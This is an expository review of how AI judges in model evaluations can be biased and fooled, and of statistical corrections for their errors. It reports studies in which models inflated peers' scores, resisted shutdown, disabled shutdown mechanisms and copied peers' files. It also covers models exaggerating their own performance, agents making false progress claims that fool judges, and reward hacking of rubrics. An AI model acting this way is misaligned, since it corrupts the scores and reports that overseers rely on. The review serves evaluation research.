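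A lenient verdict helps the target in all three conditions, so leniency in all three could mean the judges favour the target. It could also mean judges become more lenient whenever their instructions stress the importance of the evaluation, which the baseline instructions don't do. Lynch and colleagues could separate these explanations because they reversed the consequence, but this experiment has no such reversal.

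The effect also differed between the two main sets of prompts. Each of the three judges evaluated four types of response under three consequences, giving 36 comparisons with the baseline per set. On the first set, verdicts were more lenient than the baseline in 30 comparisons, and the average shift across all 36 was 2.7 percentage points towards leniency. On the second, they were more lenient in 16, stricter in 13 and unchanged in 7, and the average shift was half a percentage point.

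Gupta, Nair and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for signs that it had considered the stakes, and found none in 4,560 judgements. If this is right, a company can't detect such a bias by reading the judge's reasoning. But the search may not have worked, because its terms included "consequence" and "permanently", and a model reasoning about that much harmful text would probably have used at least one of those words.

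*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lends the conclusion some support. It reports that judges favour answers labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, and almost never mention the label when explaining a verdict. The Claude judges often did spell out their reasons, so a judge's reasoning can reveal an interest, but reasoning that mentions no interest is poor evidence that the judge has none.

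### Judging a peer that a low score would shut down

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a relationship with the target. They placed eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a fictional company where an honest assessment would lead to another AI model's shutdown, without any instruction to protect that model.

Two kinds of scenario tested whether the judge would inflate a score. In one, the judge read a year of financial data connected with its peer and gave a grade from A to C under the company's guidelines. The data showed steady losses, so the right grade was C, which triggered the peer's shutdown. In the other, the judge scored 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark. The researchers had designed the answers to score below the threshold the peer needed to stay in service.

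The judge learned about the peer from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. A trust score out of 10 summarised how well the two had worked together, with 9.5 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for one with a mixed record and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Potter and colleagues measured score inflation as an increase over a baseline, so the judge's ordinary marking errors shouldn't count as inflation.

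All the models protected their peers in some way, especially cooperative ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Models also disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied a peer's files to safety and behaved better when they thought someone was watching. The widely quoted rates of up to 99% cover all of these behaviours, not just inflated scores.

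The comparison between peers varies the judge's relationship to the peer while keeping the consequence of the verdict the same. A trust score of 9.5 might also suggest that the peer is competent, which could justify giving it the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous answer, but it can't justify an A or B for a year of losses.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the original study's models, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios but could not confirm its size. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and when Potter and colleagues reran that model with their own setup unchanged, they also got different results from their first run. A provider can update a model without notice, so a check on a judge's impartiality may soon be out of date.

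The replication added a control that kept the history the same but replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, the protection given to the human and to the AI did not differ significantly. This suggests that the judges were not showing loyalty to other AIs. They may be reluctant to give a grade that hurts someone.

Model family may still matter in other settings. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards their own model families than towards others. The tests covered situations such as sharing resources and supporting a distressed agent, and the results may not carry over to grading.

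A model can also have a stake in a verdict on itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 on shutdown decisions in three conditions. The model evaluated itself with no peer mentioned, itself with a peer mentioned, or the peer. Mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Models also protected peers, but the four fell into three groups: those that overrode the task strategically, those that refused it on ethical grounds and those that complied fully.

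Money may have a similar effect. In *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*, GPT-5 and a Claude 4 model had the chance to exaggerate their own performance to influence a budget decision. They did so more often as the sum at stake grew, and much more readily to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

### Whether the judge is following a story

All of these experiments present the judge with a story. A prompt that introduces a trusted colleague and a shutdown threshold resembles the opening of a story about saving a friend, and models are trained on many such stories. The judge may be continuing the story instead of trying to protect anyone. Potter and colleagues consider this possibility, along with imitation of patterns in the training data, an overextended idea of harm and a genuine motive to preserve others, but they claim only that the behaviour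 occurs.

Earlier work partly supports the objection. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced much of the self-preservation in previous tests to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. She also argued that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism.

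Song is right about any particular score. If a judge passes a failing model, the score is wrong whether or not the judge was role-playing. But a company also needs to know whether its routine evaluations have the same problem when they mention no stakes, and that depends on why the judge passed the model.

If the judge is biased only because it is following a story in the prompt about the consequences of its verdict, removing the story should remove the bias. Its verdicts should then be the same whether the target comes from the judge's company or another, and whether the judge runs in a training pipeline or a classroom exercise. The company would only have to leave the consequences out of the prompt.

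If the judge has a more general tendency to protect certain models or behaviours, it may act on whatever it can infer about how its verdict will be used. A rubric or a dataset's name could be enough. The bias would then persist in routine evaluations, vary with how much the judge knows about them, and perhaps grow as judges get better at guessing what an evaluation is for.

The best evidence on this comes from a small follow-up by Lynch and colleagues, who took the condition with no stated consequence and also deleted the sentence saying that the judge was part of a training pipeline. If judges had been inferring a consequence from that sentence, deleting it should have reduced their errors. Opus 4.7's error rate did fall, from 25.6% to 8.9%. The changes for Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were within the range of chance, and Sonnet's error rate rose, from 38.9% to 51.1%.

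There is therefore little sign that most of these judges were acting on an inferred consequence. In the three cases where deleting the sentence made no clear difference, they still mislabelled between 15.6% and 51.1% of transcripts. When no consequence was stated, the judges' reasoning that the researchers inspected relied on loopholes in the rubric, such as treating refusal as obedience to a higher instruction. A judge with no stake in the verdict can still read an ambiguous rubric in the target's favour if it approves of what the target did. This could affect routine evaluations even if the story explanation is entirely correct.

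### The developer's interest

The company running the test also has a stake in the result. It benefits from low scores for deception and sycophancy, and it often uses its own model as the judge. Even an impartial judge wouldn't remove this conflict of interest, because the company would still choose the seed instructions, the rubric, the threshold and which results to publish.

A company can bias its results without changing any verdicts. Suppose the true sycophancy rate is 20%, and five judging setups each measure it with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 3 percentage points. The lowest of the five measurements will on average be 1.16 standard deviations below the true rate, so a company that tries all five and publishes the lowest will report about 16.5%. This can happen without dishonesty, because the setup with the lowest rate may also seem to the company to be the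 one with the fewest false alarms.

Anthropic's transfer of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, addresses part of this problem. Meridian now controls the code and the standard seed instructions and criteria, so Anthropic can no longer revise them on its own in ways that happen to suit its models. Outsiders can still run the same tool on the same models and compare results.

But transferring Petri doesn't change who tests a new Claude model before its release. Anthropic can still choose the judge and the settings, add private seed instructions and decide what to report. Petri's third version, released at the time of the handover, is easier to adapt, so two companies can both say they used Petri after running quite different tests. To reduce the conflict of interest further, an outside organisation would have to choose the settings in advance, run the test itself and publish the result without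 needing the developer's approval.

A company with a conflict of interest may still report bad news. The mislabelling study has five authors, two of whom work at Anthropic, and its results are much worse for Claude judges than for their competitors. Readers can take such unflattering results more or less at face value, while a favourable result from the same company needs more support.

### Hiding the target's identity

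An obvious safeguard is to remove the target's name before the judge reads the transcript. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an authorship label alone. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so their choices revealed nothing about writing style. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7. The researchers paired sets that a judge had rated about equally, and presented each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

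The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, regardless of who had actually made the choice. For most judges, one label raised the score and the other lowered it. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the label changed the overall score by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, and proposals labeled as the judge's own scored slightly lower for feasibility. Hiding authorship would remove this kind of bias.

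Hiding the models' names does little about favouritism that comes from the text itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked medical answers, including their own. With names hidden, each judge placed its own answer 1.24 positions higher on average than the other judges placed it. With names shown, the gap was slightly smaller, at 1.15 positions, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias.

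The two results are compatible. The label "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, while a model's name does so only if the judge recognises the name as its own. The medical answers also had a recognisable style, which was enough to produce most of the favouritism without any label.

Another small experiment gives little reason to expect that naming an answer's author has a large effect on its score. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven models score answers with and without the author's name. Across the overall results for factual and subjective questions, scores changed significantly in 3 of 36 pairings of judge and author, where chance alone would produce about two. They found larger shifts on some politically sensitive topics, but in very small samples.

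Removing model names takes little effort. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes a practical method in which software removes every model name before the judge sees the material, keeps the names in a separate record and restores them after the verdict. Dietrich accepts that a judge might still recognise a model by its style, but considers this unlikely for texts of 100 to 300 words. The risk is greater with Petri's transcripts, which can be far longer and contain many messages by the target.

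Outsiders also have to trust that the judge worked blind. Pardasani and Singh propose that the judge publish a coded version of its score, which it cannot later change, before the target's name is revealed. Anyone can then check that the score came before the reveal, but this can't show that the judge hadn't already guessed the name.

### Hiding the consequences and planting known answers

Hiding the target's identity would probably not have solved the mislabelling problem, because the judges objected to what the training would do to future models. Not telling the judges about the training worked much better, cutting the Claude judges' errors by 40 to 58 percentage points. Nothing is lost by leaving this information out, since a judge that only has to apply a rubric doesn't need it.

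Even if the prompt leaves out what the verdict is for, a judge may be able to work it out, using the same ability that lets a target notice a test. Anthropic's use of Petri is public knowledge, so a later model could learn of it in training and recognise the format of a Petri transcript.

A company can check whether a judge's stake affects its verdicts by reversing the consequence on a sample of its own transcripts, as Lynch and colleagues did. The company doesn't need to know the correct verdicts, because any consistent difference after the reversal shows that the judge is responding to something other than the transcript. Dietrich suggests a similar comparison with and without signs that someone is monitoring the model. But a judge would still pass if it favoured the target equally whichever way the consequence ran, or if it recognised the check.

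Planted transcripts with known answers can catch a judge that favours the target regardless of the stated consequence. The company mixes them with ordinary transcripts and checks whether the judge's mistakes mostly go in one direction. If it plants 60 clear refusals and the judge labels them all correctly, the company can be 95% confident that the judge mislabels fewer than about 5% of such cases (3 divided by 60).

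The planted cases have to cover subjects on which the judge might favor a particular outcome. A judge could label 60 café conversations perfectly and still mislabel a refusal to distress an AI model. Lynch and colleagues found those subjects by reading transcripts a judge had already scored. A company that plants only the cases it thinks of in advance could miss the subjects on which its judge is least reliable.

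## Targets trained or selected on a judge's scores

All of these checks test the judge on transcripts from the current chat model. If the company then uses the judge's scores to improve that model, the judge may be much less accurate on the new model's transcripts, because training on a judge's scores favours whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

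score = true quality + bias + noise

Training uses only the judge's total score, so it can raise that score by improving the answers or by fitting them to the judge's biases. Reward hacking here means that the part of the score due to bias grows while true quality stays flat or falls.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose half of the café company's chat replies end with a short summary and half don't. People would give both kinds a 7 out of 10. The judge gives an average of 7.0 to replies without a summary and 7.5 to replies with one. Its scores vary enough that when it scores one reply of each kind, the one with the summary gets the higher score only 60% of the time.

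In each round of training, the company generates pairs of replies, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair and trains the next version to write like the winners. If *p* is the share of replies with a summary, the share in the next round is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.6 = *p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*)

| Round | Replies with a summary | Judge's average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.25 | 7.0 |
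| 5 | 74% | 7.37 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 89% | 7.45 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 99% | 7.49 | 7.0 |

A quarter of a point can reverse a ranking. A rival model with a true quality of 7.2 that adds a summary half the time would score 7.45. Before the training, the judge correctly ranks the rival higher. After 20 rounds, it ranks the company's model higher. The judge hasn't changed, but its preference for summaries used to raise both models' scores equally and now raises the score of the company's model more. Ten separate preferences of this size could eventually add 2.5 points.

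The company can have the same problem without training on the scores if it builds several versions of the model and releases the one that scores best. Repeating the test with the same judge would probably reveal if that version scored best by chance, but not if it did so because it suits the judge's preferences.

### Training against a rubric

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, every training question comes with a checklist of criteria. A judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward that training tries to increase. Developers use this method for tasks without an answer key, such as giving medical advice.

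Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a Qwen3 model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model on a separate set of 1,000 health questions with physician-written criteria. Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% and then began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

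The researchers argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this, because the bias would shift that judge's scores by the same amount throughout. But a fixed preference can have a growing effect, as the preference for summaries does in the café example. If Sonnet gave lower scores to a style that training was making more common, its scores would fall even if quality didn't. Yang, Guo and colleagues accept that their comparison alone can't rule out errors that change with the model. They also found that the answers became more uniform and template-like, which supports their interpretation.

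Ignoring a random part of each checklist at every step, so that no single shortcut always earned a reward, slowed the decline. With about half the criteria left out, Sonnet's score late in the science run averaged 57.4% instead of 50.4%, but still fell 16 points from its peak.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how a judge's accuracy changes as another model is trained on its scores. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria. The researchers then trained a model on GPT-4o-mini's scores and examined the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, or accepted an answer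 on the right topic that didn't make the required claim.

A better judge helped a great deal. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria, and when it supplied the rewards, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of new credits, with no upward trend. But the trained model's answers still seem to have got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content.

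In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a model's rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find, from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. An AI judge applied these criteria, and the measured drop was smaller when the judge came from the same family as the training judge. A company that checked its model with such a judge would therefore have underestimated the damage.

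Training on a rubric doesn't always have this effect. In writing and dialogue, two judges that compared answers without a rubric both preferred the trained model. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%, so a company that used only one of them could have reached either conclusion, depending on which it chose.

The researchers also showed that a company can look for the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by less than one point, while naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by more than seven. Training on that reward would do little to teach a model to get the important advice right.

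### Scores without the substance

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case of a high score without quality, in which a "model" gave the same irrelevant text in reply to every question. With a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, it had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The same approach scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

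This was a deliberate attack on one judge, and texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary models' scores are inflated. But it shows that a model could top these leaderboards without being able to answer any questions.

A more common risk is that the judge relies on the target's own account of its work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) altered only the written reasoning of agents that carry out tasks on websites, leaving their actions and the web pages the judge could see unchanged. When the reasoning falsely claimed progress, the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o and one other judge marked as successful rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone raised it by 5 to 10 points.

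Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect of false claims from 27 points to 18. Removing the reasoning would prevent this kind of deception, but it made judges miss more of the tasks that agents had completed, by up to 13 points. A company that hides the reasoning also loses evidence that often helps a judge understand what an agent was doing.

Reasoning can mislead a weak judge even when it isn't deceptive. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct, but Qwen3-8B judged 57.8% to be correct without seeing the reasoning behind them, and a higher share when it could see the reasoning. The researchers suggest that an argument can remain coherent after an early mistake, and that the coherence persuades the judge.

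Training a model on a judge's scores can teach it to claim success if the judge gives credit for such claims. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge could give high scores to answers that merely asserted that they were correct. Late in one training run, all eight sampled answers received full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones on those questions. Scores fell when the researchers told the judge not to credit such assertions and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content.

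### When the system contains its own judge

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) makes a broader argument about search systems, whose developers now use language models both to build and to evaluate them. A judge that rates how relevant a document is to a question can help score a search engine, and the engine can use the same judge to decide which documents to show first.

This use of judges improves search results, but Dietz argues that it creates a problem for evaluation. Researchers check a judge against people on existing systems and find that it agrees with them. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, and the score begins to measure how well the judge inside the system agrees with the judge outside it. The earlier check against people no longer applies, but the high scores lead more developers to do the same. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as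 the top 20 results from BM25, an older keyword-based method. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search method.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge called Umbrela evaluated the top 60 systems from a 2024 search competition. Umbrela and human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 8% of pairs. The researchers then reordered every system's results using Umbrela's relevance ratings and repeated the evaluation. The reordering improved the results according to the human assessments, but disagreement rose to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's ratings but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human ones.

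The café company could create the same problem by using its sycophancy judge to clean up its training data. Suppose 20 of every 100 candidate replies are sycophantic, and the judge catches 16 of them with no false alarms. After the company removes those 16, the remaining 84 include the 4 sycophantic replies the judge missed, or about 5%. If the new model writes replies in the same proportions as the filtered data and the judge makes the same mistakes, the judge will report a sycophancy rate of 0%. The actual rate will have fallen from 20% to about 5%, but the judge will no longer catch any of the sycophantic replies, down from 80% before.

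Using several judges or varying their prompts may not solve this. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that developers can build into a system anything they can build into an evaluation. They can train on the scores of a panel, or on scores from many versions of a prompt. Dietz concludes that people have to judge the current systems afresh in every development cycle, because developers can't embed human judgement in a system in the same way.

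Dietz also recommends basing evaluations on human-written material that a language model can't guess, but admits that this is getting harder. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists the questions a good report should answer and then writes the report to answer them. Human assessors had written their own secret list without AI help, but the system sometimes guessed an item on it, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. The researchers showed that a system could get nearly perfect scores if it knew or could predict such parts of the evaluation. A developer could therefore gain an unfair advantage without seeing the secret list or intending to cheat.

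### Where a partly independent judge still helps

A judge can still separate good systems from poor ones when a system contains something like the judge, but it is least reliable for comparing the best systems, which is usually the comparison developers want. Even after the reordering, Umbrela agreed with people on 82% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It did worse on the top 20 systems, where the reported rank correlation of 0.44 corresponds to agreement on about 72% of pairs.

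A second judge also helps if it shares only some of the first judge's mistakes and its verdicts are kept out of training. Suppose another judge catches 2 of the 4 sycophantic replies that the café company's first judge missed. It will report a rate of about 2.4% for the new model, which is too low but shows that the first judge's 0% is wrong. If the company then filters its training data with both judges, the only sycophantic replies left will be those that both miss, and the second judge will report 0% too.

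The rubric experiments support this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the panel of three models could expose the inflated scores because their own scores had never been used to reward the trained models. How much a company uses the second judge also matters. If Yang, Guo and colleagues had used Sonnet's scores to decide when to stop training, they would have been choosing among 30 saved versions of the model. That is far weaker selection than using Sonnet to reward every training answer, so Sonnet would probably have remained a useful check.

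A company can also avoid circularity by keeping language models out of either the test or the system being tested. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues describe how the design company Canva used a language model to create search tests in which the correct item was known from the start. The search system itself contained no language model, and Canva went on to test promising changes with people.

Human judgement is less safe from this problem than Dietz's argument suggests. A company can collect human verdicts, train a model to predict them and use its predictions as rewards. New human verdicts would show where the model's predictions were wrong, but not the errors that human readers share. If most readers like being flattered, a target trained to please them will become more sycophantic, and new readers with the same taste will approve. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues note that people who see an AI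 judge's verdict first tend to go along with it, so readers should give their own verdicts before they see the judge's. To detect sycophancy, they also need a rubric that covers more than whether they like the reply.

### Whether the target knows which model it is dealing with

A target trained on a judge's scores can adapt to that judge without knowing which model the judge is, but a target that knew might adapt even without that training. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to identify and adapt to another model *interlocutor awareness*.

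They first asked models from five families to identify the family that had written a reply. The models did best with their own family, often with an accuracy above 90%. But a model that named its own family every time would get all of those cases right. To account for this, the researchers also report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's guesses for a family that are right) and recall (the share of that family's replies it identifies):

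F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On mathematics problems, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for identifying their own family. If the five families were equally common, always answering "GPT" would give an F1 score of 0.33 (precision 0.2, recall 1). So at least in this case, much of the apparent self-recognition could be a tendency to name the same family.

Models were poor at identifying other families. Their accuracy was 33.8% for models released before their own training data ended and 14.9% for newer ones, compared with 20% for guessing evenly among five families. As targets, these models would have had difficulty identifying an interrogator or judge released after their training.

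In a second experiment, Choi, Li and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, once after being told who the judge was and once without being told. The judge then chose between the two answers. In most pairings of model and judge, the judge more often preferred the informed answer. DeepSeek judging its own answers was an exception, with the informed answers winning only 63 times for every 100 wins by the others.

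This doesn't show that the informed answers were worse for anyone else. In a related test, models explained mathematics problems to other models, and the weaker readers' accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points when the explaining model was told which model would read its explanation. Writing for a particular reader can be useful. A researcher would need verdicts from other readers to find out whether an answer has improved or only suits its judge better.

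A target might also behave differently if it recognised the interrogator. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models played a game in which each player chose how much to contribute to a common pool. Telling them that they were playing against themselves, rather than "another AI agent", significantly changed how much they cooperated. If something similar happens in safety tests, a company that uses its own model as the interrogator could partly be measuring how the target treats a copy of itself.

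In that game, too, the researchers told the models who the other players were. Identifying them from a conversation is harder. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a game in which middle-school pupils tried to spot AI players. Models that read the recorded games did better than chance but much worse than people, and many barely beat always answering "human". GPT-5.5 was far better at spotting Petri transcripts, but only when given a real transcript for comparison.

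Choi, Li and colleagues recommend hiding models' identities during evaluations. This would prevent a target from tailoring its answers to a named judge, but would not remove preferences the target had already learned from that judge's scores.

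## Estimating a rate from verdicts that are sometimes wrong

A judge will misread some transcripts even if it has no stake in the result and nobody has trained the target on its scores. Running more conversations doesn't fix this. But if the company knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true rate from the rate the judge reports. To measure how often the judge makes these mistakes, the company needs people to read some of the same transcripts.

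### Correcting the observed rate

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that answers yes or no. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean transcripts that it clears. (This sensitivity is different from the one that Chen and colleagues measured by editing scientific sentences.)

Suppose the café company's chat model is sycophantic in 20 of 1,000 conversations, a rate of 2%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 18 of the 20 sycophantic conversations and 49 of the other 980. From these 67 flags, the company reports a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Although the judge classified 949 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, only 18 of the 67 it flagged, or 27%, are real cases.

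If θ is the true rate, the observed rate *p* is

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which is 2%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges and derive a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, scoring 1,000 unlabelled answers and 200 that people had labelled. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake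 cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

The café judge overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above it. In safety testing the true rate is usually low, so false alarms cause most of the error. Raising the judge's specificity to 0.99 would lower the observed rate to 2.8%, whereas raising its sensitivity to 1 would move the observed rate slightly further from the true rate, to 6.9%.

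For the same reason, the correction is accurate only if the estimate of specificity is accurate. If the company believes the specificity is 0.97 when it is really 0.95, it will calculate a true rate of 4.3%. If it believes the specificity is 0.93, it will get a negative number, which it would have to report as zero. To estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point, people would have to read about 1,800 clean transcripts.

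### When the judge's errors differ between targets

Suppose model A misbehaves in 4% of runs and model B in 2%. The judge catches 90% of real cases for both, but its specificity is 0.98 for A and 0.95 for B, perhaps because B writes in a warmer tone that the judge sometimes mistakes for flattery. The observed rates are

A: 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 5.5%

B: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

The company would conclude that B is worse, when A misbehaves twice as often.

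Correcting both rates with the same error figures leaves them in the wrong order. With A's figures, A comes out at 4.0% and B at 5.3%. With B's, they come out at 0.6% and 2.0%. The order doesn't change because a shared correction only divides the observed difference by a constant, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth, so a shared correction exaggerates the mistaken difference most when the judge is poor.

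Lee and colleagues point out that a company can reuse one set of error rates across models if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether a case is real. For example, the judge might miss one sycophantic reply in ten, whichever model wrote it. The rates would not carry over if one model's sycophancy were subtler than another's.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where a judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepted, differed greatly between two models. The two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. Its sensitivity was 0.988 for Qwen but only 0.746 for Gemma.

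| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% |

Gemma was about 5 points better, but the raw verdicts put it 13 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. It was so wide because the formula divides by *J*, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the two models in the wrong order, even though it belongs to the same family as the model it underrated.

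A comparison can also be correct when both rates are wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The difference was almost exactly correct because the two errors happened to be about the same size. Fiedler calls this luck, and a company that checked only the difference would not learn how poor the judge was.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each target and checking whether the two values differ, but finding no clear difference isn't enough to justify using one correction for both. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero for both judges, and the two targets were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

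The company therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for every target, including a new version of a model it has already tested. In the earlier example of a company that filters its training data with its own judge, the judge's sensitivity fell from 80% for the old model to zero for the new one.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

If people have to label transcripts from each target anyway, the company can use those labels more directly. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity at all. People label a random sample of transcripts, the judge scores those and a much larger set, and the estimate is

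rate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The part in brackets estimates how far the judge's rate is from the human one.

Suppose the judge flags 6.7% of 10,000 café conversations as sycophantic. People read another 500 and find 12 sycophantic ones (2.4%), while the judge flags 40 of the same 500 (8.0%). The judge's rate on those 500 is 5.6 percentage points too high, so subtracting 5.6 points from 6.7% gives an estimate of 1.1%.

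The true rate in this example is still 2%, so 1.1% is not a good estimate. The labelled sample happened to contain more flags than usual, and the method subtracted all of them, although only about a quarter of flags are real cases. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The best weight for this judge is about 0.27, which is the probability that a flagged conversation is a real case minus the much smaller probability that a cleared one is. The estimate becomes 2.4% + 0.27 × (6.7% − 8.0%), or 2.0%. If the judge's verdicts carried no information, the best weight would be zero and the company would report the human rate.

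Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the precision of these methods. They prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their formulas give these approximate 95% margins for the café example, with 500 human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts:

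| Method | Margin around the true rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±1.1 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. If a company reads 500 transcripts and uses them only to correct its judge, it learns less than it would by counting how many of the 500 are sycophantic.

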